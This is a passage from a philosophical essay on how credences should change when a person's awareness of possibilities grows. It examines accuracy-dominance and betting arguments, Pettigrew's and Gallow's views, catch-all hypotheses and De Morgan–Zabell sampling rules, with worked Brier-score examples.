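The dispute over reverse Bayesianism turns mostly on intuitions about examples. Pettigrew tries a different method. He takes the existing arguments for conditionalization and works out what they imply when a person's awareness grows but their evidence doesn't. There are six arguments, three about accuracy and three parallel ones about bets or practical choices. All six support conditionalization as a response to evidence, but for awareness growth they support three different norms:

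- Anything Goes places no constraint on the new credences.
- The Weak Reflection Principle requires the old credences to be a weighted average of the credences the person might move to.
- Conservatism requires the person to keep every old credence.

The problem arises only for permissivists, who think that the same evidence can make more than one set of credences rational. Anyone who thinks the evidence always determines a single rational set can apply their theory of which set that is directly to the new agenda. On one such theory, people should be as noncommittal as their evidence allows, so someone who knows of four political positions and has no evidence about Jan should have credence 1/4 in each, whatever they thought when they knew of only three.

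### Expected accuracy

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's argument (2006) concerns a person who is about to learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true. An updating plan specifies a posterior, meaning a new set of credences, for each proposition the person might learn. The person learns only one of these propositions at any given world, so the plan's inaccuracy at that world is the inaccuracy there of the posterior for that proposition. The person uses their prior, meaning their present credences, to calculate the plan's expected inaccuracy.

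A person with the earlier credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 that Jan is a liberal, a centrist and a conservative is about to learn whether Jan is a conservative. If she isn't, conditionalizing gives credences of 3/5, 2/5 and 0, which have a Brier score of 0.32 if she is a liberal and 0.72 if she is a centrist. If she is, the person becomes certain of it and scores 0. The plan to conditionalize therefore has an expected score of 3/12 × 0.32 + 2/12 × 0.72 = 0.20. A plan to divide credence evenly between liberal and centrist if she isn't a conservative has an expected score of 5/12 × 0.5, or about 0.208.

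In the general proof, the worlds where some proposition E is true contribute the sum of c(w) × (inaccuracy of q at w) to the expected score, where c is the prior and q is the posterior planned for E. Dividing this sum by c(E) turns the weights into credences conditional on E without changing which q is best. Strict propriety then implies that the best q is the prior conditional on E.

In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield shows that conditionalizing on what one learns maximizes expected accuracy only in a restricted range of cases. In general, the best plan on learning P is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned P.

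Peter Brown gave a practical version of this argument in 1976, using the utility of later choices instead of accuracy. No plan has higher expected utility than conditionalizing, whatever decision the person will face, and every other plan has lower expected utility for some decision.

Both arguments are about plans. One can extend them to what people should actually do by adding a premise that Sarah Paul calls Diachronic Continence. Under this premise, someone who intends to do something if E happens must do it when E happens, unless they get a reason to abandon the intention. Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, objects that this premise isn't about accuracy and may be a practical requirement rather than an epistemic one.

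### Plans for ideas one doesn't yet have

A person can plan how to respond to each possible answer to a question before learning which is correct, but they can't plan a response to a concept they haven't thought of. Someone who wonders how they would respond to the idea that Jan is a leftist is already considering it. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that norms about planning have limited use when awareness grows.

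One of Pettigrew's two suggestions for getting round the difficulty is to treat a plan as a disposition. People can be disposed to respond to an idea that has never occurred to them, just as they can be disposed to laugh at a joke they have never heard. But Rooyakkers points out, in discussing evidence, that this works only for people whose dispositions are definite enough to determine their new credences. Many people probably have no such disposition towards ideas they have never had.

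The other way is to treat the plan as hypothetical and use it to judge what the person did. On this approach, their new credences are rational if some plan would have led to them and would have been rational to adopt, had the person been able to adopt it.

Even with these adjustments, we can't calculate a plan's expected inaccuracy. The world at which Jan is a conservative determines whether the person will learn that she is, but it contains only the propositions on the old agenda, so it doesn't determine whether they will come across the word "leftist" or "ordoliberal". We therefore can't tell which posterior to score at that world. Neither Greaves and Wallace's argument nor Brown's rules out any response to awareness growth.

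Pettigrew considers a repair he credits to Pérez Carballo. We could calculate the expectation with any coherent credence function that agrees with the prior on the old agenda and covers the ways awareness might grow. Since the growth brings no evidence, it is formally like learning a tautology, so the best plan is always to keep the old credences. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question by assuming that we should judge the new credences by an extension of the old ones.

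### Dominance over time

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, score the prior and the updating plan together rather than using the prior to judge the plan. The total at each world is the inaccuracy of the prior plus the inaccuracy of the posterior that the plan specifies there. If the plan does not conditionalize the prior, some other coherent prior, paired with a plan that does conditionalize it, has a lower total at every world.

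They also claimed that no coherent, conditionalizing combination is even weakly dominated. Nielsen (2021) gives a counterexample in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, adapted here to Jan. Someone has credence 0 that Jan is a conservative and 1/2 in each of the two alternatives. They plan to become certain that she is a liberal if they learn that she is a conservative. This plan counts as conditionalizing because the rule doesn't constrain responses to learning propositions with credence 0. But planning to become certain that she is a conservative would be more accurate if she is one, and equally accurate otherwise.

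Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring plans to give credence 1 to whatever the person learns. Every combination that violates conditionalization is then strongly dominated by one that is not itself even weakly dominated, as Pettigrew's version of the bridge premise requires.

For awareness growth, we need a more general result from Pettigrew (2020), which covers many kinds of updating besides conditionalization. Let c be the prior, and let r₁, …, rₙ be the posteriors the person might adopt, considering only their credences in the old propositions. Unless the prior is a mixture of these posteriors, there are a rival prior and a rival for each posterior that have a lower combined score at every old world, whichever posterior the person ends up with. A mixture is a weighted average:

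c(X) = λ₁r₁(X) + … + λₙrₙ(X)

The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. This is the Weak Reflection Principle. Because the result covers every pairing of an old world with a posterior, we don't need to know how awareness would grow at each world.

When evidence arrives, this principle leads to conditionalization if we also assume that the person plans to become certain of whatever they learn. The posterior for Eᵢ, rᵢ, then gives Eᵢ credence 1, and all the other posteriors give Eᵢ credence 0. The equation therefore implies c(Eᵢ) = λᵢ and c(X and Eᵢ) = λᵢrᵢ(X). Dividing the second by the first gives the conditionalization formula. When awareness grows without evidence, the person has nothing to become certain of, so only the mixture requirement remains.

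The principle does exclude some plans. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left but would raise it to 7/12 however their awareness grew. The two Brier penalties for that proposition add up to 0.4236 if she is on the left and 0.5903 if she isn't. A credence of 13/24 at both times would give lower totals in both cases, 0.4201 and 0.5868.

However, the principle permits plans that seem just as arbitrary. In one of Pettigrew's examples, the person's awareness could grow in two ways:

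| | Credence in "left" | Credence in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After "left" splits into socialist (3/12) and communist (2/12) | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| After "right" splits into social conservative (2/12) and fiscal conservative (3/12) | 7/12 | 5/12 |

Learning that there are two kinds of leftist does not seem to be a reason to think Jan is less likely to be a leftist. But the plan satisfies the principle, because the average of 5/12 and 7/12 is 1/2. It would still satisfy the principle if the credences moved to 1/100 and 99/100.

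The principle is weaker still because some of the weights can be 0. If at least one way awareness might grow would leave the old credences unchanged, we can give it all the weight, and the person may respond to every other discovery however they like. If plans are hypothetical, we can always imagine such a case, so the principle rules out no actual change of credence.

The principle can also be too strong in cases of expansion. Suppose someone has credence 1/3 in each of Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. The only new possibility they could become aware of is that Jan is a leftist, and their credences would then be 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The old credences sum to 1 and the new credences in the same three propositions sum to 0.9, so the prior is not a mixture of the available posteriors. Keeping 1/3 in each at both times would give a slightly better total score on those propositions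 if Jan is a liberal, centrist or conservative (1.333 instead of 1.337, where lower is better), but a worse one if Jan is a leftist (0.667 instead of 0.603). Keeping 1/3 therefore dominates only if we leave out the possibility that the person has just discovered.

The corresponding betting argument, which derives from one by David Lewis, has the same limits. Someone who violates the principle will accept bets now and further bets later that together lose money at every world on the old agenda.

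### Gallow's argument from changing values

J. Dmitri Gallow's argument (2019) does not use plans. Suppose someone learns for certain that Jan is not a conservative. According to Gallow, they no longer have reason to care how accurate their credences would be at a world where she is one, so they should adopt a new inaccuracy score that gives all credence functions the same value at that world. They then choose the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy on the new score, calculated with their prior. The conservative world contributes the same amount whatever they choose, so only the worlds with prior weights of 3/12 and 2/12 affect the choice. The best credences are 3/5 and 2/5 for those worlds and 0 for the conservative world.

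Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew had earlier reached the same result by leaving the excluded worlds out of the sum. As Rooyakkers explains, Gallow objected that the shortened sum is not an expectation, so the usual reasons for maximizing expected value don't apply to it.

The prior gives the evidence a credence of only 5/12, so the person knows that the prior is out of date. In 2016, in a passage Rooyakkers quotes, Pettigrew argued that this kind of flaw is a reason not to use the prior at all, but he now rejects that objection. Knowing that the prior is flawed isn't enough to rule it out, because people always know that any credence strictly between 0 and 1 is less than perfectly accurate. The objection also assumes that people should become certain of what they learn. Gallow offers a justification for that assumption, but it relies on using the prior to choose the new credences.

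In a refinement, Gallow's argument requires people to keep all their old credences. When the person with credence 1/3 in each of liberal, centrist and conservative learns that there are two kinds of liberal, they have received no evidence, so they still care about accuracy at every world. Their prior doesn't say how likely each kind of liberal is, but they can use it to evaluate new credences in the three old propositions. By strict propriety, the old credences have the lowest expected inaccuracy, which is 0.667 under the Brier score. Giving 1/4 to each of the four positions would change the credences in the old propositions to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and raise the expected inaccuracy to 0.708.

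This is Conservatism, and it rules out the response that Pettigrew defended against reverse Bayesianism. It also conflicts with Steele and Stefánsson's film example, in which someone reasonably raises their credence in a thriller after a refinement.

The argument gives no guidance in an expansion, because calculating an expectation requires credences in a set of possibilities that covers every case, and the person has just discovered that theirs didn't. If we gave the new world a weight of 0, credence 0 in "leftist" would maximize expected accuracy, however plausible the idea seemed. The practical version, which replaces accuracy with the utility of later choices, gives the same results as the accuracy version for both kinds of growth.

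The lack of guidance would matter less if apparent expansions were really refinements of a catch-all, the proposition that none of the stated possibilities is true. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends this "refinement view" and argues that orthodox Bayesianism, which entails it, is well suited to awareness growth. But if every case is a refinement, Gallow's argument always requires people to keep their old credences.

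### When old credences lose their authority

Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. He says Gallow's argument applies only if the prior still has authority for the person at the later time. If several priors were rational to begin with, a person's own prior has no rational advantage over the others. It has authority because they adopted it and see the world through it, and nothing requires them to go on doing so. Illness, bereavement or political upheaval can make people step back from their beliefs, and so can the thought that their starting credences were arbitrary. Once they have stepped back, the fact that the old credences have the highest expected accuracy when judged by those same credences is no reason to keep them.

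New evidence can also have this effect, but less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might get it. A new idea is more likely to surprise them, and it may reveal that they set their credences with an incomplete list of possibilities. It usually unsettles only related opinions. Someone who first hears of leftists may reconsider Jan's politics but not how many white rhinos are left. However, a sceptical hypothesis, such as Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world began five minutes ago complete with our apparent memories, can unsettle almost all of a person's opinions.

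Pettigrew suggests, as a rough description, that credences tend to lose their authority when a person realizes that they would have started with different credences had they known of the new possibility, and that their evidence would then have led them to different opinions today. They may respond by choosing new starting credences over the larger set of possibilities and conditionalizing these on all their evidence.

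This fits several of the earlier examples well. Someone who divided their credence evenly among three political positions would have divided it among four. Someone who took their credence of 1/3 from a large survey would still have had that credence. And someone who had always known that ten-pence coins can show Stonehenge would still have had credence 0.5 in tails, because they knew the coin was fair.

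Pettigrew intends this as a description, however, and holds that no norm governs when credences should lose their authority. That makes his view very permissive. In the earlier example, a person's credence in "liberal" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when they learn the word "leftist". Pettigrew has no grounds for criticizing them if both credences are rational responses to the evidence and the discovery really did make the old one lose its authority. Turning the description into a norm would allow some criticism, but we would then need to know what the person's starting credences would have been if they had been aware of more.

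### Changing one's mind without evidence

If people may abandon their priors, they may also change their credences when they have neither new evidence nor new ideas. Philosophers call this flip-flopping. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 on Monday that it will rain on Wednesday, and credence 0.8 on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between. The table adds the two days' Brier penalties for that proposition:

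| Credences on Monday and Tuesday | Total if it rains | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 on both days | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 on both days | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Holding a credence of 0.6 on both days dominates changing from 0.4 to 0.8. For every strictly proper and additive score, some constant credence between 0.4 and 0.8 dominates the change. Under the Brier score, the midpoint always improves the total by half the squared difference between the two credences, which is 0.08 here.

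Pettigrew accepts that someone choosing both credences in advance would be irrational to choose 0.4 followed by 0.8. But on Tuesday, Monday's credence is in the past, and 0.6 on both days is no longer available. The person can keep 0.4 or change to 0.8, and neither dominates the other, because keeping 0.4 is better if it stays dry and worse if it rains.

Pettigrew and Briggs make the same point with an example about money. Someone buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes their mind, and sells them in the afternoon for slightly less. Never buying the tickets would have left them better off whatever happened, but selling them was not irrational. Similarly, the dominance argument shows that something is wrong with the combination of earlier and later credences, but not that a person with particular earlier credences must stick to them.

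The reply also answers an argument by Rooyakkers that aims to justify conditionalization for actual credences without relying on plans. The argument adds the inaccuracy of the old credences at each world to the inaccuracy of the new ones, but counts the new inaccuracy only at worlds compatible with the evidence. Actual credences that violate conditionalization are then dominated. If awareness grows without new evidence, the new inaccuracy counts at every old world, so any change to an old credence is dominated, as in the rain example. But by the time the person has the new idea, they can no longer choose their earlier credences.

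The reply is convincing for a single change of mind but less so for a habit of switching. Someone who alternated daily between 0.4 and 0.8 would lose another 0.08 every two days compared with someone who stayed at 0.6, and they could defend each switch the same way. Pettigrew and Briggs acknowledge that a sceptic could hold that only accuracy at a time matters, and they are unsure how to settle that dispute. Anyone who also cares about accuracy over a lifetime has a reason to adopt a policy of keeping their credences steady, even if that reason can't make a particular change irrational once the earlier credence is in the past.

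### A possible loss with no possible gain

According to Pettigrew, a prior can also lose its authority when someone discovers that it has a rational flaw. Suppose someone has credence 1/3 in each of Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then notices that she might be a leftist. If they keep the old credences, the new possibility gets 0. Someone with credence 1/3 in a proposition will pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if it is true, so they will buy one on each of the three old possibilities, for a total of £3. They break even if one of those possibilities is true, because one bet pays out, but lose £3 if Jan is a leftist.

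This is weaker than an ordinary Dutch book because the loss is possible rather than guaranteed. The argument goes back to Abner Shimony (1955), and Pettigrew considers it slightly less compelling than an ordinary Dutch book argument. The expansion exposes the flaw, since the same bets carried no risk while the person knew of only three possibilities.

There is no corresponding flaw in accuracy. Credences of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0 sum to 1, so they are coherent on the larger agenda, and by the finite theorem nothing dominates them, even weakly. To see why, compare them with a rival that moves a credence of ε to "leftist" and takes it equally from the other three:

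| Credence in "leftist" | Brier score at each old world | Brier score if Jan is a leftist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6667 | 1.3333 |
| 0.01 | 0.6668 | 1.3068 |
| 0.1 | 0.6800 | 1.0800 |
| ε | 2/3 + 4ε²/3 | 4(1 − ε)²/3 |

The rival is much more accurate if Jan is a leftist, but always slightly less accurate if she isn't. Moving the credence unevenly can't eliminate this disadvantage. Someone with the original credences regards the three old worlds as equally likely and gives the leftist world no weight. Strict propriety implies that they expect any rival to be less accurate, so any rival must be less accurate in at least one of the old worlds.

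The two arguments differ because refusing the bets makes no difference at the old worlds and saves £3 at the new one, whereas raising a credence from 0 always reduces accuracy at an old world, though the reduction can be tiny. At ε = 0.01, accuracy falls by about 0.0001 at the old worlds and rises by about 0.0265 at the new one. Most people would accept that exchange, but dominance doesn't require it. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore needs a further principle to show that credence 0 in a newly noticed possibility is irrational.

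### Exploiting someone whose awareness grows

Betting arguments are stronger when people expect their awareness to grow. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 that tomorrow will be sunny and is sure that this will fall to 0.3 once they think of another kind of weather. A bookmaker could sell them a bet for 40p that pays £1 if it is sunny, and later buy it back for 30p. The bettor would lose 10p whatever the weather. Steele and Stefánsson use a similar argument to defend Awareness Reflection, which says that if a person predicts that their awareness will grow and nothing else will change, their present credences should equal those they expect to have later.

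Like the Weak Reflection Principle, this norm constrains averages and allows large changes in credence. In one of their examples, an agent has credence 0.4 in each of "sunny" and "cloudy", and thinks its later credences are equally likely to be 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6. The agent satisfies the norm even though it will violate reverse Bayesianism in either case.

The argument applies only if the person has credences about what their later credences might be and is certain that nothing, such as a mind-altering drug, will interfere with their thinking. Someone who is completely surprised by a new idea doesn't meet the first condition. It is also doubtful that vulnerability to a series of bets over time proves irrationality. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that there is an argument of this form for the more general Reflection Principle, which faces many compelling counterexamples.

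An opponent who can influence which ideas a person has poses a different threat. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay motivated by the worry that AI systems might commit to strategies before thinking of important possibilities, illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Alice and another driver head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The other driver moves first but can perfectly predict how Alice will respond. Alice is "updateless", meaning that she follows the policy that looks best from her starting point and doesn't reconsider it as events unfold.

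Suppose Alice gets 3 if only the other driver swerves, 1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks the other driver will respond sensibly to her policy, so she plans to keep driving whatever happens. A sensible driver foresees this and swerves, so Alice gets 3.

But if she sees the other driver drive on, it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve. She decides that she should have given this possibility a credence of 0.2 at the start. With this revised prior, always driving on had an expected value of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, while swerving whenever the other driver doesn't would bring 1 for certain, so she swerves. A sensible driver can predict this too, and will drive on to make her think of the possibility. Against such a driver, her willingness to revise her prior reduces her payoff from 3 to 1.

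Alice could avoid exploitation by ignoring the new possibility, but she would then crash into every driver who never swerves. The essay shows that no approach can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the agent's revised prior. It recommends revising the prior and accepting the risk of exploitation. That is good advice with these payoffs, because revising lowers Alice's payoff by 2 against a sensible driver and raises it by 11 against a reckless one. At her new credence of 0.2 in reckless drivers, the expected gain is 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.6. If that credence were only 0.1, always driving on would have an expected value of 1.7 and she would have no reason to swerve. A sensible driver can exploit her only if the credence is above 2/13, or about 0.15.

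## Reserving credence for possibilities not yet conceived

Alice had to rewrite her prior because it left no room for drivers who never swerve. A more cautious reasoner can reserve some credence in advance for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these".

Suppose someone assigns credence 0.3 to each of three hypotheses, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and 0.1 to "none of these". If they later realize that Jan could be a leftist, they can move 0.06 from the catch-all to "leftist" and keep 0.04 for whatever else they have missed. The other credences don't change, so their ratios stay the same, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example. When researchers discover a disease, the hypothesis that it causes a patient's symptoms becomes explicit, and the catch-all shrinks to the causes still unknown.

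### The trouble with "something else"

The philosopher Abner Shimony named the catch-all in 1970, but the idea is older. Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces an exchange between the statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage. Barnard said that nobody can list all the possible hypotheses. If we allow for something we haven't thought of, we no longer have the total that Bayesians divide by to make their probabilities sum to 1. He preferred likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each hypothesis. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else".

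Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, explains why this addition doesn't solve the problem. By Bayes's theorem, the credence in a theory T after evidence E is

c(T) × P(E given T) / Σ c(H) × P(E given H)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis H, including the catch-all. Galileo's observation of the phases of Venus had probability 1 on Copernicus's theory and 0 on Ptolemy's. It also had probability 1 on the Tychonic system, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. Suppose an astronomer starts with credence 0.2 in each of the three and 0.4 in the catch-all, and let x be the probability of the observation if the catch-all is true. The new credence in Copernicus's theory is

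0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4x)

This is 1/4 if x is 1 and 1/2 if x is 0. Salmon calls the question of what x should be "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future course of science.

Shimony's solution was to calculate probabilities only within the hypotheses that a particular investigation considers. Salmon's is similar. If we divide the formula for one theory by the formula for another, the sum cancels, leaving only the priors and likelihoods of those two theories. The Copernican and Tychonic systems remain equally credible whatever x is. The ratio may be all a scientist needs to choose which theory to work on, but it doesn't determine how much to bet on either, since the right stake depends on whether the credence is 1/4 or 1/2.

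### De Canson's defence

De Canson argues that catch-alls are not defective. The critics argue that we don't know a catch-all's content, so we can't tell how it relates to the evidence and have no basis for a credence in it. De Canson replies that we can know a lot about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the most likely option. Similarly, a physicist impressed by how many past theories have failed can be confident that nobody has yet formulated the true theory.

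De Canson also argues that the same difficulty affects ordinary propositions. People with no training in physics may understand supersymmetry no better than they understand "some other theory", yet nobody calls supersymmetry a catch-all. And scientists often struggle to say how well the evidence supports a theory they fully understand.

Romanovskiy anticipates part of this defence and finds a difference of degree between a catch-all and a theory like supersymmetry, which at least some people understand. Nobody knows how many hypotheses a catch-all contains, what they will be called or what their content will be. Patrick Maher suggested in 1995 that we can still judge unformulated theories by their likely virtues. For example, we might doubt that the next theory will be simpler than the present ones. Romanovskiy objects that scientists use a theory's content to judge what kind of simplicity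 matters and how to weigh it against other virtues. He concludes that assigning a prior to the catch-all is very difficult, though not demonstrably impossible, and that assigning a likelihood is even harder.

In de Canson's examples, the giver's tastes and the failures of past theories are evidence about how much credence to give the catch-all. They don't help determine Salmon's x, because an astronomer can't infer from a long record of failed theories how probable the phases of Venus would be on a theory nobody has formulated.

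### Is all awareness growth refinement?

De Canson makes the more ambitious claim that orthodox Bayesianism never needed a special device for future discoveries. For de Canson, an orthodox Bayesian holds that credences should obey the probability axioms on an algebra and change by conditionalization, and that the algebra's trivially true proposition is a necessary truth. An algebra that contains "novel" and "poems" must also contain the catch-all "neither a novel nor poems". On this view, the catch-all has the same status as "it will not rain".

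Apparent expansions are therefore refinements. Suppose the recipient has credence 0.5 in "novel", 0.3 in "poems" and 0.2 in "other", and then learns about short stories. "Other" splits into "stories" and "something else still", just as "poems" would split if they learned to distinguish verse from prose poems. In both cases, they learn to distinguish possibilities that were there from the start.

This would make the accuracy argument much easier to apply to a growing agenda, because a refinement, unlike an expansion, can't make dominated credences undominated. The credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 6/12 that seemed to become coherent when "leftist" appeared could have been coherent from the beginning if the agenda had included a catch-all, with 1/12 in "none of these". But coherence is then a weaker requirement, because it allows any non-negative credences in the rival hypotheses that sum to at most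 1.

The hardest case for the refinement view is someone convinced that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems. This person fails to recognize "neither" as a possibility, rather than giving it a credence of 0. De Canson replies that they have mistaken a contingent proposition for a necessary one, which is a failure of logical omniscience. Orthodox Bayesianism already faces that problem, so awareness growth adds nothing new to it. This is a fair defence of orthodoxy, but it leaves open what such people should do when they discover short stories.

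The view also gives little help to someone who has considered "none of these" but given it a credence of 0, because "leftist" then gets a credence of 0, which conditionalization can't raise.

Even a positive reserve can be too small. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.05 in the catch-all and then hears of a new theory that explains several known results better than any existing one. The theory may deserve a credence of 0.5, but it can't have more than 0.05 unless the physicist lowers some of the old credences. De Canson's view is compatible with lowering them, because it concerns how to represent awareness growth and leaves open which norms should govern it. The surprise party in Steele and Stefánsson's example could have been part of "something else" all along, and thinking of it would still make an affair less credible relative to a warm friendship. So a further argument is needed to show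 that a new hypothesis should take its credence only from the reserve and leave all other credences unchanged.

Romanovskiy accepts catch-alls but denies that people must always include one, and he concludes that two arguments for this requirement fail. For those who want a catch-all, he recommends a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that gives it neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood. If the reserve for Jan's politics is an unspecified number r between 0 and 1, someone who regards the three known positions as equally likely has credence (1 − r)/3 in each. They can still say that each has probability 1/3 if one of the three is correct. But the Brier score requires a number for every credence, so we can't use it to score theirs until they specify r.

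Romanovskiy wrote before de Canson's article appeared, and the two start from different assumptions. Romanovskiy's framework treats it as certain that one of the listed options is correct. Someone choosing between Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian restaurants, who has forgotten the Mexican one nearby, can therefore have an agenda with just three options. De Canson treats only necessary truths as certain, and it isn't necessary that dinner will be one of those three. De Canson's reading is better for asking how accurate the person is about the real world, where they might end up eating Mexican food, while Romanovskiy's is closer to what the person has in mind.

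### Shadow propositions

A catch-all represents the possibility that all the listed answers are wrong. People can also suspect that they are missing an idea without knowing what question it would answer. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) represent this suspicion with shadow propositions, placeholders for propositions a person knows they may be unable to express. Each world in their model has its own vocabulary. Some of the worlds a person considers possible may contain only propositions they understand, while others also contain one or more shadow propositions. Someone who is unsure whether they have thought of everything divides their credence between the two kinds of world.

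When the person becomes aware of a new proposition, they discard every world that has no shadow proposition. They then rescale their credences in the remaining worlds to sum to 1 and replace a shadow proposition in each with the new one. A discovery that involves two new basic propositions requires worlds with at least two shadow propositions. If the person had credence 0 in all such worlds, the model does not constrain their new credences.

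Discovering a new possibility can change someone's opinions about propositions they already understood. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, someone watches another person behave oddly and concludes that the person is irrational. Suppose the observer has credence 0.9 that they understand the whole situation, and would have credence 0.8 in irrationality if they do and 0.3 if they don't. Their overall credence in irrationality is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. When they become aware of a fact they had not considered, they learn that they hadn't understood the whole situation, so their credence in irrationality falls to 0.3. The odds of irrationality go from 3:1 to 3:7, which violates reverse Bayesianism, even though the observer only conditionalized on having missed something.

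Shadow propositions therefore explain some of the counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism without treating the change of mind as arbitrary. But they don't determine how to interpret a discovery. In another example, the person considers only one world possible, and it contains two shadow propositions, one true and one false. When the person becomes aware of a real proposition p, they have to decide which of the two it corresponds to. If their credence that p corresponds to the true one is α, their credence in p is also α, and the model allows any value from 0 to 1. Restaurants face a similar uncertainty when they choose whether to display a health grade. If a restaurateur expects customers who have never heard of the grades to read them as pass or fail, hiding a B may be sensible, even though B is above average.

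### A number for the reserve

In one kind of problem, a simple rule gives the reserve a number. Someone samples objects one at a time without knowing which kinds exist, like a naturalist recording animals in unfamiliar country. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces the rule to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who proposed a version of it in 1838. If the naturalist knows of no kinds in advance and has made n observations, the probabilities for the next one are

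- θ/(n + θ) for a new kind
- k/(n + θ) for a kind seen k times

where θ is a positive number that measures how much the naturalist expects novelty. Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball of weight θ. Whoever draws a coloured ball, which has weight 1, puts it back with another of the same colour. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of an entirely new colour.

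Suppose θ = 1 and the first three observations are A, A and B. The fourth is a new kind, C.

| Next observation | Probability after A, A, B | Probability after A, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/4 | 2/5 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| C | not yet known | 1/5 |
| A new kind | 1/4 | 1/5 |

A is twice as probable as B both before and after the discovery, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But the probability that the next observation is neither A nor B rises from 1/4 to 2/5, so C's probability doesn't come only from the old reserve. The rise occurs because the naturalist has seen a C, which is evidence as well as a new idea.

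The reserve shrinks as observations accumulate, but it never reaches zero. With θ = 1, the expected number of different kinds after n observations is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 for n = 100 and 7.5 for n = 1,000, and grows without limit.

According to Zabell, a naturalist who does not yet have the concept of a giant panda has beliefs about patterns of repetition. The naturalist can have a credence that the third animal will be of the same kind as the first without being able to name either. This is Zabell's answer to the worry that no one can have a probability for seeing a panda before having the concept of one.

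Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, derives the rule from preferences among bets on these patterns. The person is assumed to maximize expected utility, and their preferences must reflect four further assumptions about their credences:

- Two patterns have the same probability if they contain the same number of groups of each size.
- Every finite pattern has a positive probability.
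- The probability of seeing a particular known kind next depends only on how often it has appeared and on n.
- The probability of seeing a new kind next depends only on n.

The first assumption, partition exchangeability, means that the order of the observations and the identity of the kinds don't affect the probability. For example, "the first two match and the third is new" should be as probable as "the second is new and the third matches it". With θ = 1, the rule gives each a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

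We can then calculate a person's θ from their fair price for a single bet. After the first observation, the probability p that the second will be a new kind is θ/(1 + θ), so θ = p/(1 − p). Suppose the person values money in proportion to its amount and considers 50 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the second observation is a new kind. Their θ is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. If their fair price is 20 cents, their θ is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

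The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. It implies that someone with θ = 1 who has seen 100 different kinds in 100 observations has the same credence in a new kind next, 1/101, as someone who has seen a single kind 100 times. Most people would expect more novelty in the first case. Schipper also derives a more flexible rule, studied earlier by Jim Pitman and Zabell, in which this probability can depend on the number of kinds seen so far, m:

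- (αm + θ)/(n + θ) for a new kind
- (k − α)/(n + θ) for a kind seen k times

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability of a new kind is about 0.50 after 100 observations, each of a different kind, and about 0.015 after 100 observations of the same kind. This rule also preserves the ratios between the probabilities of known kinds when a new one appears. After A, A and B, the ratio of A's probability to B's is 1.5 to 0.5, or 3 to 1, and seeing C doesn't change it.

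Schipper shows that partition exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that these ratios stay the same. Theo Kuipers proposed a rule in 1973 that violates both conditions. Its ratio between two known kinds is (k₁ + λ/m)/(k₂ + λ/m), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of times each has appeared, m is the number of known kinds, and λ is a positive constant. If λ = 2, the ratio of A to B is 1.5 after A, A, B and rises to 1.6 when C appears.

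All these rules apply most naturally to repeated sampling under similar conditions. Schipper suggests that researchers and funding agencies could use them to predict whether a project will produce something new, but scientific theories don't arise from this kind of sampling. The rules also concern only whether something new will appear. According to Schipper, discoveries in this model don't overturn a person's beliefs, because those beliefs were never about what the novelties would be like. A physicist can use the rules to estimate the chance of a surprise, but not to determine how a surprising theory should affect confidence in the old ones.

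### What dominance implies about the size of the reserve

Once the other credences are fixed, only one credence in the catch-all avoids accuracy dominance. Someone with credence 0.3 in each of three exclusive hypotheses must have credence 0.1 in the catch-all, because the four credences are dominated unless they sum to 1.

Dominance doesn't determine how to divide credence between the catch-all and the known hypotheses. After observing A, A and B, every positive θ gives coherent credences in A, B and "a new kind", so no choice of θ is dominated. Even a reserve of 0 is undominated, for the same reason that credence 0 in "leftist" was. Expected accuracy doesn't settle the choice either, because every coherent person expects their own reserve to be the most accurate.

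The actual observations can favour one value of θ over another. The table shows the total Brier penalties for three forecasts of whether the next observation will be a new kind, made before the second, third and fourth observations.

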